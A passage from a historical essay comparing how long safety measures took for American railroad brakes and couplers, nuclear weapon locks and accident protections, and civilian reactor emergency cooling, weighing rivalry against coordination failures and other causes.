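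The trials of 1887 ended much the same way, but Westinghouse attended and then spent about three months working on the problem. He enlarged the pipe so that a pressure wave would travel quickly along the whole train, and changed the triple valve to let air from the pipe straight into each car's brake cylinder. That autumn at Burlington, Coffin watched a fifty-car train, going downhill at 40 miles an hour, stop within 500 feet with hardly a jolt. The figures are Coffin's recollection, but trade journals of the time also reported the quicker action.

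In 1888 the Association obtained a partial waiver of the patent rights to Janney's coupler and made couplers of that type the standard. The waiver made it easier for other manufacturers to produce compatible couplers. When joined, two Janney couplers looked like two hands with their fingertips hooked together. They locked when the cars met, so nobody had to stand between the cars to couple them.

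Until late 1887, railroads had a valid technical reason not to put air brakes on their longest freight trains. That reason did not apply to shorter trains, and the western lines had already begun using air brakes on freight trains.

The prospect of a law may have helped bring about the trials years before one passed. Coffin says he overheard Rhodes tell a visitor why the railroads were paying for them. Rhodes said the public would soon demand a law because men like Coffin kept stirring up feeling, and "we want to know what it will be safe to buy". The story may be inaccurate, because the remark flattered Coffin and he was recalling it some sixteen years later.

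### Coffin, the unions and Congress

Before Coffin joined the Iowa commission, it had described trainmen's deaths and injuries as probably an inevitable part of their work. He wrote to religious and family newspapers across the country, once mailing more than 2,000 letters in a day. There were no national accident figures, so he estimated them from Iowa's. When he presented his estimates to other states' commissioners in Washington, many refused to believe him. Kentucky's commissioners then collected their own figures and reported that his estimates were too low.

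The railroad unions, called brotherhoods, were slow to demand better equipment. They presented their members as skilled enough to avoid accidents, and Williams-Searle found that many members blamed the injured for their injuries. That changed as injuries mounted and companies stopped finding lighter jobs for disabled men. In 1889 more than 10,000 members of the Brotherhood of Railroad Brakemen signed a petition for safety legislation. The next year Iowa passed a law, drafted by Coffin, that required enough air brakes on each train by 1893 and automatic couplers on all cars by 1895.

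The Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railroad regulator created in 1887, strengthened the case with national figures showing that one trainman in 117 had died on the job in the year to June 1889 and one in 12 had been injured. President Benjamin Harrison called for a federal law in December 1889. Eno Center for Transportation's *President Benjamin Harrison (1889-1893)* notes that Harrison and New York's railroad commissioners cited the steamboat laws as a precedent.

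McDonald writes that almost everyone involved agreed by 1891 that something had to be done. Coffin recalled, however, that railroad presidents and general managers came to the House committee's hearings to oppose the bill. Most admitted that automatic couplers were desirable and would have to come, but they objected to any legislation. Some southern lines said they would defeat the bill even if it cost them thousands of dollars. He also recalled that a few lines broke with this policy of delay.

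### The Safety Appliance Act

President Harrison signed the Safety Appliance Act on March 2, 1893, after a House vote of 181 to 85. From January 1, 1898, every train in interstate traffic had to have enough cars with power brakes for the engineer to control its speed without brakemen using the hand brakes. Every car also needed couplers that locked on impact and that workers could release without going between the cars. The Act specified what the equipment had to do without naming Westinghouse's brake or Janney's coupler, and the industry had already chosen devices that met the requirements.

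Each violation carried a $100 fine. Under the Act, an employee injured by a train without the required equipment had not accepted the risk merely by staying in the job after learning of the violation. This removed one of the railroads' main legal defenses, but only in such cases.

The Interstate Commerce Commission extended the deadline to August 1, 1900, after many railroads had said that the depression of the mid-1890s prevented them from buying brakes. In 1903 a second law covered all vehicles on interstate lines and required power brakes on half of the cars in each train. The Commission raised that share to 75 percent in 1905 and 85 percent in 1910.

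### Casualties before and after

McDonald reproduces yearly figures for coupling accidents from a trade journal, the *Railway Age Gazette*. The table adds rates calculated from them.

| Year | Trainmen | Deaths in coupling | Injuries in coupling | Deaths per 1,000 trainmen | Injuries per 1,000 trainmen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1893 | 179,636 | 310 | 8,753 | 1.73 | 48.7 |
| 1894 | 160,033 | 181 | 5,539 | 1.13 | 34.6 |
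| 1899 | 178,851 | 180 | 5,055 | 1.01 | 28.3 |
| 1900 | 191,198 | 188 | 3,803 | 0.98 | 19.9 |
| 1901 | 209,043 | 163 | 2,377 | 0.78 | 11.4 |
| 1908 | 281,645 | 198 | 3,116 | 0.70 | 11.1 |

The injury rate fell by 29 percent in the first year, long before the Act required any brakes or couplers. The depression was probably part of the reason, since less freight meant fewer cars to couple. The 60 percent fall between 1899 and 1901 fits the August 1900 deadline much better, though the timing does not prove that the deadline caused it. Both cars need the new coupler for it to work automatically, so most of the benefit arrives late however the device spreads. Increasing the share of cars with the coupler from half to nine-tenths would raise the share of automatic couplings from 25 to 81 percent.

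Aldrich's comparison with Britain makes it unlikely that a general trend toward safer railroads explains the decline in American trainmen's deaths. Between 1889 and 1901, coupling deaths per thousand trainmen fell by about a fifth in Britain and by more than half in the United States. American deaths from falls and overhead obstructions, the main dangers of hand braking, dropped from 3.25 to 2.03 per thousand.

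The work as a whole became only a little safer. American trainmen's death rate from all causes fell from 8.52 per thousand in 1889 to 7.35 in 1901. Deaths from causes other than coupling and braking therefore rose from about 3.5 to 4.5 per thousand, which canceled nearly half of the drop in coupling and braking deaths. The railroads supplied the early figures themselves and probably left out many injuries. Congress did not require monthly accident reports until 1901, and better reporting may make some of the later progress look smaller than it was.

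### Rivalry or failure to coordinate?

Usselman and Aldrich emphasize different causes. Usselman asks why companies that might have wanted air brakes could not easily adopt them alone. Aldrich, who also wrote *Death Rode the Rails* (2010), a history of American railroad accidents, begins with why companies had little reason to care about safety. Thin traffic and high wages led American railroads to economize on track and labor, and the law made accidents cheap for them. In his account, regulators, workers and a few managers campaigned for better equipment in the 1880s, and railroads began installing it after 1888 because it promised higher productivity as well as safety. Both historians date the start of adoption to before the Act.

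Neither explanation is enough alone. That injuries cost railroads little can't explain why the Northern Pacific was so far ahead of the national average. Difficulty coordinating isn't a full explanation either, because railroads could coordinate when they wanted to. Glock describes how they adopted a shared system of time zones on a single day in 1883, and how southern lines changed the width of 13,000 miles of track over two days in 1886. Both changes made it easier to run trains across the country. Safer coupling mostly benefited brakemen, which may be why it took longer.

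There is much less evidence that rivalry caused the delay. McDonald reports that railroads generally opposed regulation because of its cost and its expected effect on efficiency. A company could fear those costs because its rivals would not have to pay them, but a company without rivals could dislike them too. The federal law would have bound competing interstate lines equally, yet most railroad officials at the hearings opposed it. If air brakes made freight faster, competition for customers should also have encouraged railroads to install them.

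The railroads were therefore more like Schelling's hockey player than like the two firms in the earlier example, because each had more reason to install the new equipment as more of the others did. Interchange also gave each railroad some reason to let others pay, since a company that bought brakes for its cars could not keep all of the benefit.

Failure to coordinate probably explains more of the delay than rivalry does, especially before 1888, when there was neither a proven brake for long trains nor a standard coupler. After that, the cost of the equipment and the low cost of injuries to the railroads matter more. A single company that owned every freight car in the country could have chosen one brake and one coupler without negotiating, but it would still have had little reason to hurry if an employee's death cost it only about $200.

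## Locks and accident protection for American nuclear weapons, 1945 to 1991

The American government owned all its nuclear weapons, so it did not need to get a thousand companies to agree on changes, a step that had delayed railroad brakes. Its competitor was the Soviet Union, which tested its first atomic bomb in 1949. Over the next four decades the United States built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons and kept many of them on bombers, ships and foreign bases. Officials worried about accidental detonations, which called for safety measures, and unauthorized use, which called for control measures. Both kinds of measures often came years after the danger was known.

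### Always and never

A weapon meant to deter an attack must always work when the president orders its use and must never explode otherwise. These demands conflict. A lock that stops a rebellious officer will also stop a loyal one who never receives the code. Writers on nuclear weapons call this the always/never dilemma.

A Soviet first strike could have destroyed bombers on their runways and cut Washington off from its commanders. The armed forces therefore wanted weapons that crews could use within minutes, even with damaged communications, and they gave this readiness priority over preventing accidental or unauthorized detonation.

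Bomber crews at first kept a bomb's nuclear material separate and inserted it on the way to the target, according to *US Nuclear Weapon Safety and Control*, a student paper at MIT (Elliott, 2005). Until they inserted it, an accident could set off only the bomb's conventional explosives. This protection disappeared as weapons became quicker to use, because from 1957 the United States built them with the nuclear material already sealed inside.

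In 1958 Fred Iklé and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute close to the Air Force, examined the chances of accidental and unauthorized detonation. Sandia, the New Mexico laboratory that engineered the weapons' non-nuclear parts, developed devices to keep a warhead inert until it had gone through a real flight. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) dates their installation in existing weapons to 1959 through 1961. Stevens, a Sandia safety engineer for three decades, recalls that the laboratory often had such hardware working long before the military asked for it. He also recalls that Sandia treated its delivery dates for new weapons as absolute and, as far as he knew, never missed one.

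### Thin custody in Europe

During the 1950s the United States moved nuclear weapons to the countries of its NATO allies. The West German and Italian governments did not ask when or how the weapons might be used, according to the National Security Archive's *The U.S. Nuclear Presence in Western Europe, 1954-1962, Part I*. American law required the weapons to stay in American custody, but some were already on allied aircraft and missiles, ready for launch.

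In late 1960, members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw nuclear matters for Congress, visited more than fifteen weapon sites in eight countries. The committee sent its findings to President Kennedy in February 1961, with a letter warning of unauthorized use and accidental detonation under a "fictional" custody system (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1961). At a closed hearing with General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, committee chairman Chet Holifield called the arrangement "token custody" and said the members had feared sabotage or a "Colonel's Revolt" (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1962). One base had relied on local commercial telephone lines to reach NATO's commander in Paris.

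Sandia had already invented a coded switch as a safety device for weapons such as demolition charges, which could not use a flight sensor because they never fly. Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist who had seen a briefing on this work, went on the committee's trip as its scientific adviser. Stevens credits him with realizing that the switch could solve the custody problem by letting an ally hold the weapon while Americans held the code.

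Sandia called the lock a "prescribed action link". According to Stevens, the armed services insisted on "permissive action link" instead. Stevens also reports that some of the high-level studies of 1961 concluded that guards were enough. The journalist Eric Schlosser writes in *Command and Control*, his 2013 history of nuclear weapon safety, that the Joint Chiefs doubted that any single device could increase both safety and readiness. They considered the weapons in Europe safe enough given what the military needed from them.

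Lemnitzer told the committee that locks were useful where allies might get hold of a weapon. But he feared that American troops could be "disarmed in effect" if a nuclear explosion destroyed the headquarters that was supposed to send the code. The committee shared part of this concern. Holifield wanted locks on the weapons in allied countries but objected to putting them on weapons aboard American ships.

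### Kennedy's order of June 1962

Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending weapons to the allies until plans for locks were under way, according to the National Security Archive. On June 6, 1962, the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* committed the government to buying locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those assigned to American forces.

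An attached memo by Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, listed four things a lock might do, in order of difficulty:

- stop a mentally disturbed individual from firing a weapon
- meet the legal and political requirements of American control
- prevent unauthorized use by American or allied troops during a crisis or in combat
- keep a weapon useless to an organized group or foreign power that had seized it

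Wiesner thought the available equipment would help a great deal against a disturbed individual and would deter troops from using the weapons without authorization. Protecting a captured weapon needed more research.

Wiesner gave Kennedy five options for putting locks on nuclear weapons. The smallest covered missiles in Italy and Turkey and bombs for allied aircraft on alert, and cost about $3 million. The largest covered every weapon sent to the European theater, cost about $23 million and would take until August 1964. Kennedy chose the largest. Wiesner considered even that cost relatively small, so expense is a poor explanation for why other weapons had no locks.

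To answer worries about readiness, Wiesner pointed out that any level of command could hold the code, even the American custodian at the site. If the custodian held it, the weapon would be as ready as it had been without a lock, but the custodian would also be as free to use it.

### Minuteman and the disputed zeros

Kennedy's order did not cover long-range missiles in the United States. The Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (August 1963) put off a decision on locks for the Air Force's new silo-based missile until a feasibility study was ready.

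Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, said that until 1977 the code for unlocking the missiles was eight zeros, and that every crew knew it. But the Pentagon told Congress that nobody had ever used such a code to enable a Minuteman, as reported in Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

Blair (2015) replied by citing the Air Force's own manuals. In a 1973 edition, crews were to keep the code switches at zeros under normal conditions, and the launch checklist had no step for entering anything else. In a 1978 edition, they were to insert an unlock code. Blair also quoted an official history of the Strategic Air Command, the part of the Air Force that ran the bombers and long-range missiles. The history described a 1977 program to remove the enabling code from the launch centers, so that crews would have to receive it with the order to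 fire.

The manuals support Blair's account, but a normal switch setting does not prove that zeros were the working code. The official history is stronger evidence, because if the command had to remove the code from the launch centers in 1977, the crews had access to it before then, whatever its digits were. The denial that Nextgov reported concerned only the digits.

According to Blair, outside control of the code was introduced fifteen years after the first Minuteman deployment, to save money. The Strategic Air Command wanted fewer launch crews, which meant longer hours and letting one officer sleep on duty. The new code replaced the protection of two officers staying awake to watch each other.

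During the Cold War, missile submarines did not need a comparable code from outside to launch their missiles. The Navy relied on requiring several people to act together. In 1970 Richard Shay, the civilian member of a safety review, argued that a knowledgeable crew member could tamper with a Polaris missile and launch it. The Navy offered some immediate fixes, and the two military members who had backed Shay dropped their support. Stevens recounts that Shay persisted alone and that the Navy eventually had to make changes costing millions of dollars.

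### Goldsboro, Palomares and Thule

In January 1961 a B-52 bomber on airborne alert broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two nuclear weapons. One came down by parachute with little damage, and the other fell free and broke apart. Neither exploded. In a 1969 memo publicized by Eric Schlosser, Parker Jones, a Sandia safety supervisor, concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe.

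Sandia had already designed a modification that would have made these bombs safer in such an accident. Stevens writes that the modification kits were on their way to the Air Force when the plane crashed. The Air Force then took bombs of this type out of service until it had modified them. Stevens knew of no procedure at the time for checking whether the military installed safety improvements promptly.

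In January 1966 a B-52 collided with a refueling plane over Palomares, Spain. The conventional explosives in two of its four bombs went off and scattered plutonium, and the United States removed about 1,400 tons of soil and vegetation. Two years later another B-52 crashed and burned near Thule, Greenland. The explosives in all four of its bombs detonated, contaminating the sea ice.

The Strategic Air Command cut back its airborne alert after Palomares and ended it after Thule. Stevens notes that the flights were expensive and that missiles had taken over the most urgent targets. Ending the flights therefore reduced military readiness less than it would have a few years earlier.

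### The criteria of 1968

On March 14, 1968, less than two months after the Thule accident, the Pentagon official Carl Walske set numerical limits on the risk of an accidental nuclear explosion. The chance was to be no more than 1 in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal storage and operation, and no more than 1 in a million in an accident such as a crash or fire. Work on the limits had begun in 1967, so Thule cannot have prompted them, although it may have sped up the work.

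Walske also required that if an accident set off the conventional explosives at any single point, the chance of a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT be at most 1 in a million. Stevens explains that the wording mattered because one earlier reading accepted a 1 in 1,000 chance of such a yield at the worst point, since there was perhaps only a 1 in 1,000 chance that an accident would set off the explosives there. Multiplying the two gave 1 in a million, but the second number was little more than a guess.

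The limits had some effect even on urgent projects. In 1972 a safety committee found that the Army's planned antimissile system might not be safe in an accident. The Army had accepted a higher risk for the whole system than Walske's limit allowed, and he objected. A special review then found that a single electrical fault could fire the launch circuits of one of the missiles. Engineers corrected this weakness but could not fix some other problems on schedule, so the Army had to keep each warhead disconnected until shortly before the missile went into its silo.

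### The retrofit campaign

In 1972 Sandia developed a set of protections to keep stray electricity from arming a weapon in a crash or fire. The first bomb with these protections entered the stockpile in 1977. But the older F-4 aircraft that carried this bomb in Europe could not operate one of the new devices in flight. Stevens proposed that the ground crew operate it as late as possible before takeoff. The Air Force instead bypassed the device, which left bombs on alert with only one of their two new protections.

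Thousands of older weapons lacked the new protections. By the end of 1973 Robert Peurifoy, Sandia's new director of weapon development, had concluded that bombs carried by aircraft were a high safety risk. He proposed adding the protections to four older types. A presidential task group later found it "distressing" that the government had identified the technical means of making weapons safer in 1973 but did not begin modifying them until 1984.

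The House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), the report of three physicists led by Sidney Drell of Stanford, found that the program for improving existing weapons had used its limited budget to favor producing new ones. Officials had also left some old weapons unmodified because they expected to replace them. The senior safety post at the Department of Energy, which by then built the weapons, had been vacant or filled only temporarily for more than three years.

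The panel recommended modern electrical protection for every weapon. For every weapon carried by aircraft, it also wanted explosives that were much less likely to detonate in a crash and fire-resistant casings for the plutonium. It saw no technical reason to delay. But the safer explosive had only about two-thirds of the energy of the ordinary kind, pound for pound, so it made a warhead heavier for the same yield. In 1983 designers had left it out of the W88, a warhead for the Navy's new Trident missile, and had placed the warheads close to rocket fuel that could detonate.

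Officials denied that the weapons were unsafe. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney told reporters that the W88 was safe when properly deployed and met current standards (Los Angeles Times, 1990). A British minister told Parliament that all three members of the Drell panel had testified that the American stockpile was safe (Hansard, 1991). Yet *Nuclear weapon safety*, an article on the panel's work, concluded that most of the stockpile would need modification or retirement to meet the modern criteria. These claims can all be true if "safe" means that an accidental explosion is very unlikely, not that engineers have shown the risk to be as low as the criteria require.

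### How long the remedies took

The table shows how much time passed between a clear description of each hazard and its remedy. Stevens traces concern about scattered plutonium to 1956, ten years before the Palomares accident.

| Hazard | Described by | Remedy | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak American custody on NATO bases | 1960 | Locks due on all weapons there by 1964 | 4 years |
| Unauthorized launch by a Minuteman crew | 1963 | Code held outside the launch center in 1977, according to Blair | 14 years |
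| Nuclear explosion in an accident | 1958 | Modern protection in a new bomb in 1977; work on older weapons from 1984 | 19 and 26 years |
| Plutonium scattered by a crash or fire | 1956 | Safer explosives still missing from some aircraft weapons in 1990 | More than 34 years |

These delays include time spent inventing the safety measures. The eleven years from 1973 to 1984 are better evidence of neglect, because by 1973 engineers had described both the danger and a workable remedy.

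### Sagan, Schlosser and the absence of a detonation

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan used the American nuclear record to test two theories about dangerous technologies. According to the first, an organization can prevent serious accidents if its leaders put safety first, build in backups, train people well and learn from mistakes. According to the second, from the sociologist Charles Perrow, accidents will eventually happen in systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways and that leave little time to intervene. Sagan found a long series of close calls, many of them during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, even though the Strategic Air Command's strict discipline, ample funding and overwhelming reason to avoid an accident should have made it a favorable case for the first theory.

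Thule was one of Sagan's main examples. The bomber was circling there to monitor a radar station that warned of Soviet missiles. If it had crashed into the station and a bomb had exploded, commanders would have lost contact with the radar and the bomber at the same moment, as they would have in a Soviet attack. The bomber patrol, a backup meant to prevent a mistaken war, could therefore have helped cause one. Sagan also argued that people hid or reinterpreted errors to protect themselves and their organizations, which limited what anyone learned.

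Schlosser reached a similar conclusion in a history built around a 1980 accident at Damascus, Arkansas, where a dropped tool punctured a missile's fuel tank. The missile exploded, killing an airman and throwing its warhead out of the silo. The warhead did not detonate. Schlosser credited engineers such as Peurifoy with reducing the danger, but thought luck had also played a large part.

No American nuclear weapon has ever caused a nuclear explosion by accident. Leveson (2019), in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, credits careful engineering and simple mechanical protections, and gives Palomares and Thule as examples. The modern protections she describes date from 1972, after both crashes, but older design features deserve some credit, since the conventional explosives in six bombs went off at the two sites without causing a nuclear explosion.

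The record is too short to show that the weapons met the 1968 criteria. Elliott counts dozens of accidents. If each of 30 accidents had carried a 1 in 100 chance of a nuclear explosion, which is 10,000 times Walske's limit, there would still have been about a 74 percent chance of no explosion. With a 1 in 10 chance each time, that figure would have been about 4 percent. The record is therefore good evidence against a very high risk, but it is not enough to tell a small risk from a tiny one. The Drell panel wanted the burden of proof to fall on those who claimed that a weapon was safe.

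### The arms race and other causes

The arms race best explains the delays where protection had military drawbacks. Lemnitzer objected that locks might leave American forces unable to fire in a nuclear war. The Drell panel likewise reported that Cold War programs had put warhead yield and missile range ahead of safety. Such direct statements of motive were mostly missing from the railroad case.

Protection was still possible during the arms race. Kennedy ordered the NATO locks four months before the Cuban missile crisis, when fear of the Soviet Union was intense. The race also explains only part of the delay in retrofitting older bombs. It made new weapons seem more urgent, but an agency with a limited budget and no enemy might also have preferred new equipment to repairs.

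Conflicts of interest inside the government also mattered. The service that would use a weapon chaired its safety reviews, and most of the members reported to it. Stevens found that the civilian member submitted or joined more than 90 percent of the dissenting opinions between 1960 and 1975. The Army, Navy and Air Force also competed for missions and money, though there is little direct evidence that this rivalry delayed a particular safety device. Rivalry between laboratories could improve safety, because they competed to design better locks. The Drell panel wanted to keep two independent design teams and have each laboratory look for flaws in the other's weapons.

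Secrecy removed much of the outside pressure that had helped change the railroads. Lorenzo Coffin could mail thousands of letters about injured brakemen, but Holifield assured Lemnitzer that his committee had kept its concerns about weapons custody out of the press. Managers could also suppress criticism within Sandia. In 1967, Sandia engineer Tom Brumleve wrote a memo titled "Let's Get Serious About Nuclear Safety", which pointed out how few people worked on safety compared with reliability. Managers recalled the memo because they feared it would damage Sandia's standing, and kept a single copy on file. Stevens adds that they also acted on some of its concerns.

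Many of the remaining problems went away when the Cold War ended. *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, published by the Los Alamos Study Group, a disarmament group, reports that most of the Drell panel's concerns had been resolved by the mid-1990s, largely because the government retired the older weapons. Their retirement fits the view that the arms race had kept them in service. But Congress and the press had begun to examine the weapons' safety in 1990, just as the Soviet threat was fading, so it is hard to tell how much of the change came from the scrutiny and how much from the reduced threat.

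## Civilian nuclear reactors in the United States, 1954 to 1979

A nuclear power reactor splits uranium atoms to heat water into steam, which drives a turbine that makes electricity. Congress first allowed American companies to own such reactors in 1954, when officials feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would be first to make nuclear electricity practical. A second race began in 1963, when General Electric and Westinghouse started selling reactors at a loss to win customers.

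The main safety dispute of the period was over emergency cooling, which had to keep a reactor's fuel from melting if its ordinary cooling water escaped. Power companies ordered 75 reactors between 1965 and 1968 alone, but the government's main test program first tried emergency cooling on a working nuclear core in December 1978.

### The race between states

The federal Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) produced the country's nuclear weapons and at first had a near monopoly on nuclear technology. In a 1953 speech, Thomas Murray, one of its five commissioners, described a "nuclear power race" and warned that countries short of energy would move toward the Soviet Union if the Soviets won. Walker and Wellock find in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (2010) that energy forecasts gave no reason to develop nuclear power quickly. Officials mostly wanted to protect American prestige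 and to show that nuclear technology could do good as well as harm.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 directed the AEC to keep making weapons, promote commercial nuclear power and protect the public from its hazards. The last two jobs could conflict, since strict rules might drive away the companies the AEC was trying to attract. In 1955 commissioner Willard Libby said the great danger was that "unnecessary regulation" would kill the new technology at birth.

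The companies were in less of a hurry, because nuclear plants cost more than coal plants and executives did not expect quick profits. Much of the pressure came from Congress. In 1956 Chet Holifield and Albert Gore, of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, proposed that the government build six pilot plants, and supporters argued that the country was falling behind Britain and the Soviet Union. The bill failed narrowly. The AEC, which wanted private companies to build the plants, now had to show that those companies were making progress.

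Companies also worried about paying for a severe accident. Private insurers offered up to $60 million of coverage per reactor, and General Electric said it would stop work on an Illinois plant unless the government offered more. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 added $500 million of government coverage. It made compensation for victims more certain, but it moved part of the cost of a severe accident from reactor owners to taxpayers, which weakened one of the owners' financial reasons to be careful.

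### A license in two steps

A company that wanted to build a reactor first applied for a construction permit. The design could be unfinished as long as the application had enough information to give "reasonable assurance" that the plant could run at the site without undue risk. After building the plant, the company needed a separate license to load fuel and operate it.

Licensing reactors in two steps gave researchers several years between the construction permit and the operating license to settle open safety questions, and the AEC saw no other way to develop the technology quickly. But by the time the AEC decided on the operating license, the company building the plant had already spent most of the money. A change that would have been cheap at the design stage could now require rebuilding part of the plant, which is the Collingridge dilemma on a small scale.

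In January 1956 a group of power companies led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor on Lake Erie, within 30 miles of Detroit and Toledo. A breeder produces more nuclear fuel than it uses, but engineers had much less experience with breeders than with water-cooled reactors. The AEC's panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, had too little information to be confident that the reactor could run there without endangering the public. The AEC's own staff was more optimistic because the companies had agreed to run more tests.

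While the application was still under review, AEC chairman Lewis Strauss told a House committee that he planned to attend the groundbreaking ceremony on August 8. On August 2 the commissioners approved the permit by three votes to one. Commissioner Harold Vance conceded that they would not ordinarily approve a permit before they were satisfied about safety, but said that waiting "might delay a very important program". Murray, who had warned of the nuclear power race three years earlier, voted against it.

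Vance's remark is direct evidence that the hurry affected a safety decision, although he also thought the open questions would very probably be resolved. The AEC was in a hurry because it wanted visible results, not because of rivalry among the power companies, which were working together.

The AEC refused to give the advisers' report to Michigan's governor and offered it to the Joint Committee only in confidence. In 1957, Congress responded to this dispute over secrecy, rather than to an accident, by requiring the AEC to publish such reports and hold a public hearing on every reactor application. The Joint Committee's staff advised against splitting the AEC in two, mainly because a separate regulator would have had trouble finding qualified people.

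### General Electric against Westinghouse

In 1963 General Electric agreed to build the 515-megawatt Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey for a fixed price of $66 million. According to Walker's *Containing the Atom* (1992), the company expected to lose money but hoped to show that nuclear plants could produce cheaper electricity than coal. Westinghouse made similar offers. The two companies sold twelve plants in the next three years, and they lost hundreds of millions of dollars on their fixed-price contracts.

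Orders then grew faster than even the manufacturers had expected. The table gives Walker's figures, though Walker and Wellock count four orders for 1965 rather than seven.

| Year | General Electric | Westinghouse | Other makers | Total reactors ordered | Share of all new generating capacity ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 17% |
| 1966 | 9 | 6 | 5 | 20 | 36% |
| 1967 | 8 | 13 | 10 | 31 | 49% |
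| 1968 | 9 | 5 | 3 | 17 | 47% |

The reactors also got much bigger. By the mid-1960s the industry had operated only plants of about 200 megawatts or less. In 1966 the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, chose two General Electric reactors of 1,065 megawatts each. Between the order for Oyster Creek in 1963 and its opening in 1969, the AEC issued construction permits for 38 larger reactors, 28 of them between 800 and 1,100 megawatts.

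Competition helps explain the increase in size. Larger plants cost less per unit of electricity, and the manufacturers needed that saving to compete with coal. But the manufacturers had been scaling up coal plants too since the early 1950s, with apparent success, and even a monopolist would have wanted the lower costs. The boom also had other causes. Power companies were linking their networks, which made it easier to sell spare electricity from a large plant, and concern about air pollution was making coal less attractive.

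The Atomic Energy Commission's regulatory staff grew by about 50 percent between 1965 and 1970, while its licensing and inspection caseload grew by about 600 percent, leaving each employee with nearly five times as much work on average. The average wait for a construction permit rose from about a year to more than 18 months, and one utility executive compared the process to the Spanish Inquisition.

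Competition with coal more clearly delayed action on the warm water that nuclear plants released into rivers and lakes, where it could harm fish. Cooling towers would have helped, but the AEC said it had no authority to require them. It also opposed bills to give it that authority unless coal plants had to meet the same conditions, because it feared putting nuclear power at a competitive disadvantage. Congress eventually passed a law that covered most coal plants as well. By then many companies were adding cooling equipment because lawsuits and delays had become more expensive than the towers.

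### Why larger reactors depended on emergency cooling

Operators can stop the splitting of uranium atoms within seconds, but the radioactive material left in the fuel keeps producing heat. This "decay heat" starts at roughly 6 percent of the reactor's full output, or about 180 megawatts for a large reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat.

Water normally carries this heat away. If a large pipe broke, the hot, pressurized water would rush out, and the uncovered fuel could melt. An emergency cooling system had to get new water into the core before that happened. It also had to protect the zirconium tubes that held the fuel. At high temperatures zirconium reacts with steam, giving off more heat and flammable hydrogen. The tubes could then become brittle and shatter, and the core could collapse into a heap that water could no longer cool.

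For small reactors, engineers trusted the containment building, a steel or concrete shell around the reactor, to hold radioactive material even if the core melted. Larger cores produced more decay heat, and manufacturers had not enlarged the containment buildings in proportion. Molten fuel might melt through the concrete floor, or hit water and cause a steam explosion that broke the building open. In October 1967, an AEC task force concluded that a meltdown was improbable but that the containment could fail if the emergency cooling failed.

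The manufacturers had already improved their designs after the advisory committee pressed them. *The Commercial Demand is Born*, an unsigned online history, describes the changes they made in 1966. General Electric added a second system for flooding the core and a way to lower the pressure so that water could enter. Westinghouse added tanks that would use compressed gas to push water into the reactor.

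These groups disagreed about how much testing the new systems needed. In February 1968 the manufacturers told the AEC that their designs were safe enough without major new research, and an industry task force complained that researchers spent too much time on very unlikely accidents. The advisory committee was less confident. Its executive secretary, Raymond Fraley, had pointed out in March 1967 that nobody had fully tested the safety systems under the conditions of a major accident. The AEC's regulatory staff wanted more research but did not think permits should wait for the results.

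### Tests that kept slipping

The AEC planned to answer these questions with a small test reactor in Idaho called LOFT (Loss-of-Fluid Tests). In the early 1960s it hoped to have the reactor ready by 1965. The first plan was to drain the cooling water and let the core melt, but in 1967 the AEC changed the goal to testing emergency cooling. The table shows how the date of the first such accident test with a nuclear core kept changing. *Seventies*, another unsigned online history, gives the actual test date.

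| When the estimate was made | Expected date of the test |
|---|---|
| January 1964 | Winter of 1968 |
| July 1965 | April 1969 |
| September 1967 | May to December 1971 |
| Early 1970 | Late 1974 |
| Actual test | December 1978 |

Walker blames the delays up to 1970 on factors including poor management by the contractor Phillips Petroleum, the change of goal, and stricter quality standards for the test reactor. The AEC also moved money from research on ordinary reactors to the fast breeder, which its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, called a "priority national goal".

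Commercial rivalry explains little of this, because the government ran and paid for the tests. The AEC also increased its safety research budget, from about $24 million in fiscal 1963 to an estimated $35 million in 1966. In 1965, before the order boom, officials considered the tests important but not urgent. Their mistake was to keep approving much larger reactors while the test results were delayed further.

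### The Semiscale tests and the rules of 1971

In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho ran a series of small preliminary experiments called Semiscale. They heated a nine-inch model core with electricity, let the cooling water escape through a break, and then injected emergency water. Steam pressure kept the emergency water from reaching the core, and about 90 percent of it flowed out through the same break.

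The model differed from a real reactor in many ways besides its size (a real core was 12 feet long), so the result did not prove that emergency cooling would fail in a power plant. But it surprised the investigators and cast doubt on the calculations behind every plant's safety case. The advisory committee had already noted, when it reviewed Westinghouse's water tanks, that much of their water might escape through a broken pipe, according to *The Commercial Demand is Born*.

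The results came at a bad time for the AEC, because power companies wanted faster licensing and Seaborg was asking President Nixon to support the breeder reactor. The AEC tried to keep the results from the public and even withheld them from the Joint Committee. In June 1971, before its own task force had finished studying the problem, it published interim criteria for emergency cooling. The criteria let companies choose their own methods but in effect limited how much heat a reactor could produce, which would force some plants to run at lower power.

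The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group founded in 1969, called the interim criteria vague and meaningless, and some scientists at the AEC's laboratories shared its doubts. Other critics wanted to shut down the 11 plants then operating. The AEC began public hearings in early 1972 and held them on 135 days over a year and a half. The hearings produced more than 22,000 pages of transcripts and exposed disagreements among the AEC's experts. The final rule made small but important changes to the interim criteria.

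The rule seems to have been cautious enough. *Seventies* reports that the LOFT tests, 43 of them by the end of 1982, confirmed that the calculations the rule required left a margin for error. Still, the critics were right that the AEC lacked evidence in 1971.

### The end of the AEC

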